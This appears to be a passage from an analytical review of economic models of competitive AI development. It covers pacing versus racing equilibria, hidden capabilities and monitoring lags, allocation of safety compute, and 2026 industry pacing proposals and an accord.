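If the safety threshold rises faster, firms give up less by pacing, because they can move faster without danger. Racing also becomes less dangerous, because the gap between a racing firm and the threshold grows more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, so faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain and may make racing harder to sustain.

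The next table applies their formulas to the example, with a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. The slope is the increase in hazard per unit of distance.

| Safety speed g | Pacing is an equilibrium if the slope is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if the slope is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Almost 1 | 2 | 4 |

With a slope of 6.4, as in the example above, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 rules out racing. But both equilibria exist at every speed in the table when the slope is 3, so the firms may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as they can. As g approaches 1, the extra profit growth from racing and the extra danger shrink in about the same proportion, so neither comes to outweigh the other.

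This result holds only if the hazard starts at zero and builds up gradually. If it instead jumps to a fixed 0.3 as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, the two cutoffs are (1 − g) and 2(1 − g), which both fall to zero as g approaches 1. Pacing becomes possible when g reaches 0.7, and racing stops being an equilibrium when g passes 0.85. Whether safety research alone could end a race thus depends on how dangerous a small overshoot is, which is unknown.

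More patient firms also find pacing easier when the hazard keeps rising with distance above the threshold, since they give more weight to the dangerous years late in a race. If g is almost 1, cutting the discount rate from 3 to 2 halves both cutoffs for the slope. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

### The threat of a future race

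So far each firm's speed has depended only on current capabilities and the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms base their speed on what happened earlier. Firms can then retaliate as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by racing forever after any departure from joint pacing.

The threat is credible if racing is an equilibrium, since neither firm then gains by backing out of the punishment. Fudenberg and Koh ensure this by assuming that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under that assumption, the firms can sustain permanent joint pacing exactly when it is worth at least as much as joint racing from every capability level they will pass through.

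In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a lab also had to be patient enough, because it could go fast for a whole generation before its rival responded. Here the rival sees a breach immediately and can't be left behind, so breaking the agreement leads only to joint racing. With the main model's exponential profits, the condition for pacing is the same as before, and the threat of joint racing doesn't extend pacing to lower levels of risk.

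With other profit functions, it matters that the condition must hold at every capability level. If the firms expect some future system to be so profitable that racing from that point would beat pacing, they can't sustain permanent pacing, even if pacing is better at every earlier level. They might still pace until they approach that system's level. The last generation in a repeated race creates a similar difficulty.

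Memory also allows equilibria that give both firms higher payoffs than pacing does. Fudenberg and Koh construct one in which the firms take turns racing while the other waits. It requires a constant hazard in the middle range, and the sum of the discount rate and the hazard must be below α. A discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 would qualify in the example. One firm goes above the threshold immediately, which exposes both to a danger that joint pacing would avoid. Firms that cooperate may therefore choose a profitable amount of risk over none, so leaving the terms to them does not guarantee the pacing that would protect the public.

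### Models that rivals can't see

A firm can respond to a breach only after learning of it. In the version of the game with hidden capabilities, a new model becomes public after a fixed lag L. Until then, the model earns the firm nothing extra and creates no danger. A firm that secretly starts racing can do so for a time L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − g)L for as long as the race lasts.

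The value of cheating is easy to write down if the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. It is

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first part is the cheater's profit while its rival is still pacing, and the rest is its profit once both race. Pacing can hold as long as this total is no more than the 0.4 that pacing is worth. The longest lag that meets this condition is as follows.

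| Hazard above the threshold | Yearly hazard, on the ten-year scale | Longest sustainable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | None |
| 0.6 | 6% | About 11 months |
| 0.75 | 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 0.9 | 9% | 6.1 years |
| 1 or more | 10% or more | Any |

With a hazard of 0.75 and a lag of 2.7 years, the cheater's lead raises its later profits about 14 percent above those from a race that started level, which is just enough to make up for the danger. At a hazard of 0.6, joint pacing is only slightly better than joint racing, so even a small lead makes cheating worthwhile.

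The years in the table depend entirely on the chosen time scale, and a faster technology would shorten them all. If one unit of time were a year, a hazard of 0.6 would allow a lag of only about a month. The pattern therefore matters more than the numbers. Secrecy does no harm to an agreement when the danger is very high, or when it is so low that there is no agreement to protect. At intermediate levels of danger, whether firms pace can depend on how soon they learn about each other's models.

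Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their progress before they release a model, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company, such as METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would shorten the lag only if rivals quickly learned what they found. This advice seems to contradict the founding model, in which public capabilities often make the race riskier, but teams in that model can't respond to what they learn. When firms can respond to each other, information also makes their threats effective.

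The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful, since developers use them internally. If the danger began when a firm built a model, a cheater would face it for the whole lag before earning anything extra. That would make cheating less tempting, but a secret race would also endanger the rival before it knew the race had begun.

The longest sustainable lag is constant in this model because no firm can ever move faster than 1. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of two countries that agree to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted.

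In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. About four fifths of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. After two years of pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader then has less time to detect a breach and respond, so it must monitor more closely to deter one. Cooperation ends after about 19 months, when the necessary monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from the pause. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and at double the cost neither country would want to begin. If both sides carried out matching, verified safety research during the pause, the agreement could last about 25 months.

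These dates come from illustrative values, many of them judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan also assumes how much each country gains from cooperating. If computing power keeps growing, the direction of the effect is more certain than its timing. As in the other model, mutual racing is always an equilibrium too.

### Where safety progress comes from

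In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. No firm funds safety research, and each decides only whether to wait for the threshold to rise. But AI systems increasingly do research themselves. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. Better AI speeds up capabilities research, which produces still better AI. It can also speed up safety research, which makes it possible to use more capable AI safely. If only the capabilities loop takes hold, frontier AI will probably quickly exceed the level that can be used safely.

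One argument for racing is that safety researchers need powerful systems, both to study and to help them, so a faster race would also speed up safety progress. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that doubling the speed halves the time spent with each level of AI. Both sides can have a point. Suppose AI at capability level A produces A units of safety progress a year. A developer that advances steadily from level 1 to level 3 in two years collects 4 units on the way. A developer at half the speed has only 3 units after two years, but it has 8 when it reaches level 3 after four years.

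After two years, the fast developer has made 4 units of safety progress and the slow one 3. But the slow developer has only reached capability level 2, and the fast one had just 1.5 units when it passed that level. The slower developer is better prepared at each level of capability, however strongly safety progress depends on the quality of the AI, as long as both developers use the same share of it for safety. The comparison at each level is the relevant one if the danger depends on how far capability has outrun safety. The comparison by date would matter more if the main threat were a rival's AI that would arrive on a fixed date anyway.

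The extra time may also be worth more at some levels than at others. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly improve safety research but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. If developers can manage only limited restraint, they would do best to use it there. Carlsmith isn't sure that such a period will exist or last long, and adds that early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving developers practice in coordinating. A plan to race ahead and stop only at the last moment also raises doubts about whether anyone will stop. With a constant g, Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no reason to prefer pausing at one level over another, apart from their distance above the threshold.

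Safety research also uses chips in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), as it does in Gan's race between labs, but this paper studies a single lab. Nobody knows how productive the safety research is. The lab must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

By the end, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so the lab has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes just over 17 months with all the lab's computing power on safety. The lab has 30 months in total, since full-speed development takes 18. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no division of computing power would satisfy both limits.

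Computing power quadruples in a year in this model, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Gan finds that a lab that concentrates on safety first and then follows that path can meet both limits if safety research is at least about 70 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, its risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent.

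A lab in Gan's model keeps the benefit of its own safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the two firms share one threshold, so a firm that spent money to raise it would also protect its rival. If the firms had to pay for g, each would be tempted to leave the work to the other, and g might be lower than either would like. Governments or charities that funded safety research could then make pacing easier by raising the threshold and relieving the firms of the cost.

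### Other limits of the model

In the model, both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers have to estimate their safety range, and two of them may disagree. The firm with the higher estimate would see its own progress as pacing, while its rival would see a breach. If the agreed response to a breach is to race forever, an honest disagreement could start the race that both wanted to avoid.

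There may not be a single threshold. A reader commenting on *AI for AI safety* calls the idea of a safety range dubious because an AI's safety depends on much besides its capability. Carlsmith accepts that the picture is simplified and lists other complications it leaves out, including that capability has many dimensions and that developers can choose an unsafe method even when a safe one exists.

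Exponential profits make the incentive to race equally strong at every level of capability, because each step multiplies profit by the same factor. If the gains from better AI eventually level off, firms have less reason to race later. The model requires the discount rate to exceed α − β, so it can't describe two firms that expect their profits to keep growing faster than they discount them.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse only two firms. By the same arithmetic, if a third firm lowered its rivals' profits as much as the second does, growth from joint racing would fall to α − 2β, which is zero in the example. All three firms would then prefer joint pacing at any level of risk. But a firm that slowed down alone would still give up (1 − g)α, so racing would remain an equilibrium up to an effective hazard of 1. More rivals would give the firms more reason to want an agreement and more firms to monitor,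 but would not make any of them more willing to slow down first.

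## A calibrated race: one developer's restraint against a common rule

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan instead lets each lab build up safety knowledge through its own research, and assigns numerical values to every part of the race. In the model, three competing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three labs as a group, they would take 69 months, with about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

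Several inputs are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures depend on that scenario. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions produce the gap.

### How a lab divides its chips

The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its capability grows at the rate

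research productivity × √(research share × total compute).

Total compute doubles every six months. Research productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff, because better AI helps with the research. At full speed, a lab needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and 3 for the second.

Cutting the share of compute a lab spends on research delays it less than proportionally, because its total compute keeps growing. Halving the share moves the finish from 18 months to 22. Under the common rule the share is 0.06 percent, about an eight-hundredth of the racing share, yet the takeoff lasts less than four times as long. By month 69, total compute has grown about 2,900-fold, so that share amounts to more than three times the chips a racing lab used for research at the start.

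The danger comes from the state hazard of having a model and the step hazard of training a stronger one:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−S).

S is the lab's safety knowledge. If the lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. In the repeated races, a careful round protected a team only in that round, whereas here part of the recurring safety effort also lowers the hazard later.

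The benefit of a pause depends heavily on its timing. If a lab stops capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff, while safety research continues and compute stops growing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent. By the same formulas, a 12-month pause halfway up the capability scale would lower it only to about 67 percent, because the lab would spend the pause with a much more dangerous system and would already have faced a quarter of the hazard.

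A month's delay therefore lowers the hazard still to come but adds a month of exposure. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard the value of a month. At the racing pace it is 8.3 percent, so one more month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083. If safety research produced no knowledge, the value would be negative at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

### Why each lab hurries

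Each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff. If no catastrophe happens, every lab keeps a business worth 1, and one also wins a commercial prize worth 3. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to the prize by about 1.08. A lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

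Suppose three level labs are racing and one considers finishing a month sooner.

- It receives its payoff a month earlier, which is worth 0.25 percent at Gan's discount rate.
- Its chance of winning rises by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3 and the lab expects 2 in total, so this raises its payoff by 2.5 percent.
- It adds to the danger, but its own systems account for only a third of the industry's hazard. The extra hazard therefore costs it a third of the value of a month.

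The lab stops speeding up when a third of the value of a month equals 2.75 percent, so the value itself must reach 8.25 percent. With N labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest (0.075 here) and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half here).

A common rule changes this calculation because all the labs finish together. No lab's odds of winning improve, and the labs as a group bear all the hazard they count. They accept another month of delay whenever it lowers cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percent, which is 1/33 of the threshold for a lab delaying alone.

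### The contest and the hazard externality

Racing labs behave differently from labs under the common rule for two reasons: they compete for the prize, and each ignores two thirds of the danger it creates (the hazard externality). Gan removes these two factors one at a time.

| Case | Hurdle for a month's delay | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
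| Each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

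The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard behaves as if every gain from speed, including its gain from the contest, were three times as large. Either remedy alone would close more than half of the gap, so it would be wrong to conclude that the contest causes 91 percent of the problem.

The split also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when done before removing the hazard externality and 20 percent when done after. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains more of the gap.

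### More labs and open publication

Adding labs raises each one's hurdle, because each accounts for a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to beat. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research, and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, each puts in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81 percent. These results assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down when others enter, although total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five labs.

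Open publication has the opposite effect. Suppose every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research then brings every lab's finish forward equally and gains no advantage in the race. It also raises the hazard for the whole industry in the same proportion as it speeds up the finish. Each lab therefore weighs the full danger against the benefit of finishing sooner, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone setting their research shares.

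In Gan's ideal case, teams receive the research itself, so none can hold a lead. This goes further than the public capabilities of the founding model, where teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't copy them.

Actual publication would fall short of the ideal. A delayed release gives the developer a head start, and any private research restores a reason to hurry. Foreign developers, which Gan's model leaves out, would also receive the findings. The only danger in the model is losing control of AI, which is tied to the labs' own development. Open publication could let many more people build systems that they could misuse, and including that danger might make the policy look much less attractive.

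### When one lab holds back

Gan also fixes one lab's research share at a low level and calculates how the other two respond. The next table compares the result with that of a rule that imposes the same share on all three.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk under a common rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
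| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit in the first row comes from the restrained lab's own systems. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent. Their decision to slow down lowers it further, to 57 percent.

In a race among N labs, a small act of restraint by one lab leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each lab keeps anyway. With two labs, this always holds. With three, the threshold is 3 times, which is exactly the value Gan assumes, so a small step produces no response in either direction. With four, the threshold is 8 times, and below it the rivals would want to speed up.

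By Gan's formulas, a cut to 0.06 percent would lower the restrained lab's own expected payoff by about a fifth and roughly double each rival's, because the rivals would benefit from the lower risk and have one fewer serious competitor. A cut to 10 percent would leave the restrained lab's payoff almost unchanged, because the lab would gain about as much from the lower risk as it would lose by falling behind. In this scenario, however, this smaller cut would remove only 7 of the 75 percentage points of risk.

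Under the common rule, each lab's payoff is more than three times what it is in the race. A voluntary pledge to follow the same rule would still fail. If two labs stayed at 0.06 percent, the third could raise its share to 7.7 percent, finish in 30 months and win the prize nine times in ten. This would raise its payoff by about 70 percent and the risk of catastrophe from 6 to about 22 percent.

### What the calibration builds in

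Gan takes the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The 40 percent that Gan uses to estimate how fast safety knowledge grows also comes from the scenario, where it is the risk when outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would reduce risk by the same amount. If a pause would reduce it by less, delay is worth less than the model implies.

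Gan didn't measure the strength of the contest either, but assumed that racing labs put 50 percent of compute into capability research and chose κ to match. At that share the value of a month is 8.3 percent, while discounting and the hazard externality justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so the contest has to account for the rest. Gan acknowledges that the contest's large role therefore follows almost directly from the assumed share and danger. If the contest were half as strong, the labs would use 8 percent of compute for capability research and the risk would be 49 percent.

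No value of κ fits if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because the same total danger then falls into fewer months and a month's delay brings more exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, exposure cancels 6.4 of the 11 percentage points that extra knowledge would bring, compared with 2.6 of 10.8 in the main case. A share of 50 percent is then no longer an equilibrium, since a lab would do better either by almost stopping or by racing as hard as it can. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this stretch, so the calibration fails over a good part of that range.

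The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. The labs would then exceed the 50 percent share even without a contest, because a month's delay would protect too little. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan argues that assuming one should raise them. But someone who thinks the full-speed risk is that small can't use the model to conclude that the contest drives the race.

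With κ kept at 0.075 instead of refitted, the model has a solution for every takeoff length. Labs race at the 95 percent maximum when takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months. The finding that competing labs go much faster than a common rule would allow is therefore more robust than any percentage assigned to its causes.

The labs in the model choose their speed but not their safety effort, which stays at 5 percent of compute. The model therefore can't show whether competition erodes precautions, which is the question the founding model was built to answer. Gan fixes safety effort because customers bring the labs no income during the takeoff, so a lab free to choose would lose nothing by moving all its customer compute into safety. Adding customer revenue would make safety effort a real choice, but it would also give labs another reason to want better models early.

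The low risk under the common rule depends on long extrapolations. Compute must keep doubling every six months for almost six years, even though the labs use nearly all of it to serve customers. Safety research must also keep producing knowledge at a steady rate, cutting the hazard almost 400-fold by month 69. At three quarters of the assumed rate of learning, the common rule still holds the risk to 7.4 percent, but Gan doesn't test whether the returns to safety research might run out.

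A shorter delay reduces the risk less. If the common rule can postpone the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent. Interpolating between Gan's figures gives a risk of roughly 61 percent for a six-month limit.

Finally, Gan's labs keep a constant research share, so unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't retaliate when a rival sprints. The model may therefore understate what a voluntary agreement with good monitoring could achieve. The common rule maximises the labs' own payoffs. It would be stricter if it counted the lives of everyone else, and looser if it counted the benefits of earlier AI to everyone else.

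### Who pays for safety compute

Racing labs turn part of any improvement in safety into speed. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their pace, but they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied a related problem in which developers buy compute and divide it between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them win.

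When compute becomes more expensive, developers in such a race can afford less performance and less safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found that when developers are alike, a higher price promotes safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Suppose performance is proportional to compute and safety to its square root. A price rise that cuts all purchases to a quarter then cuts performance to a quarter but safety only to a half. If safety were proportional to compute and performance to its square root, the same price rise would cut safety more than performance, leaving developers with systems too powerful for their precautions.

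Subsidies also have mixed effects. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can stay ahead while being careful. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes the race safer, but subsidizing one that is only slightly more so often makes it more dangerous. A government would therefore have to judge how careful developers really are, which is difficult when all of them have reason to look careful.

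Without new money, a lab must take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two for a single lab whose regulator limits both the services customers lose and the delay to each new capability. Taking compute from customers leaves development dates unchanged, while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays both better models and the point when research chips become available to serve customers.

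The better source of compute depends on how many of those chips customers could use once the takeoff is over. If customers would then have more than 63.5 percent of all compute, delay would be a large loss to them, and they should give up compute now. If they would have less, capability research should give up some too. At one extreme, customers get all the compute that capability research no longer needs, and at the other they stay at 45 percent, because chips built for training may not suit them.

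If customers give up about 2.1 months' worth of services over the takeoff, mostly early, when safety knowledge has the longest time to be useful, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous scenario. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. This result changes if the lab devotes more than about 64 percent of its compute to research. In its 2026 accounts, one frontier lab reported that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers, though that includes more than capability research.

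Unlike a slowdown, customer-funded safety lets a competing lab keep its place in the race, because the lab gives up revenue but reaches each capability on the same date. However, the companion paper does not model rival labs, and racing labs might treat the lower risk as a reason to speed up.

### Pacing proposals and an accord in 2026

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council, thinks the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other.

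The commercial prize was growing at the same time. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion scaling AI over five years, and notes that labs must outpace competitors to profit from that spending. In Gan's model, raising the prize from half to three quarters of everything at stake pushes racing labs to the 95 percent maximum.

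On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord includes no penalties and no limit on speed.

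Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. A law requiring the same four layers would still let each lab choose its speed. The accord might still reduce the risk by increasing safety effort. If audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though labs would raise their research share to 75 percent. That is a larger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1 percent. But the accord sets no safety share, and Gan doesn't estimate how much the audits would change.

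A common rule that the companies wrote themselves could break competition law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration objected that leading companies might use such an exemption to protect themselves from competitors. Race models partly support both sides, since a binding limit reduces the danger and also raises the labs' profits. Gan suggests distinguishing limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but adds that the model can't show that an exemption would be harmless.

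In early September, before the accord, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called for something closer to a common rule. He told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns by individual companies were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

Amodei (2026) discussed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three resemble the accord's audits and would mainly affect safety effort, while the last two would affect speed, as Gan's common rule does.

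Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

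In the model, a lab that finishes six weeks after two rivals that are level with each other has a 31 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent. If one of Gan's three labs stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of the takeoff, the risk would fall from 75 to about 73.6 percent under the formula for a pause. If all three stopped, it would fall to about 70.5 percent.

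Delaying one training run may not stop a lab's other research, though, and its rivals keep working. If the delay affected one of Gan's labs only as much as stopping all work for three days, the risk would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might just be a natural gap between generations of models, which outsiders can't easily check. Another reader argued that a lab may reasonably refuse to stop alone if it believes its own AI is more likely to turn out well than a rival's. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium. Gan's model leaves it out because its labs are equally dangerous at any given speed.
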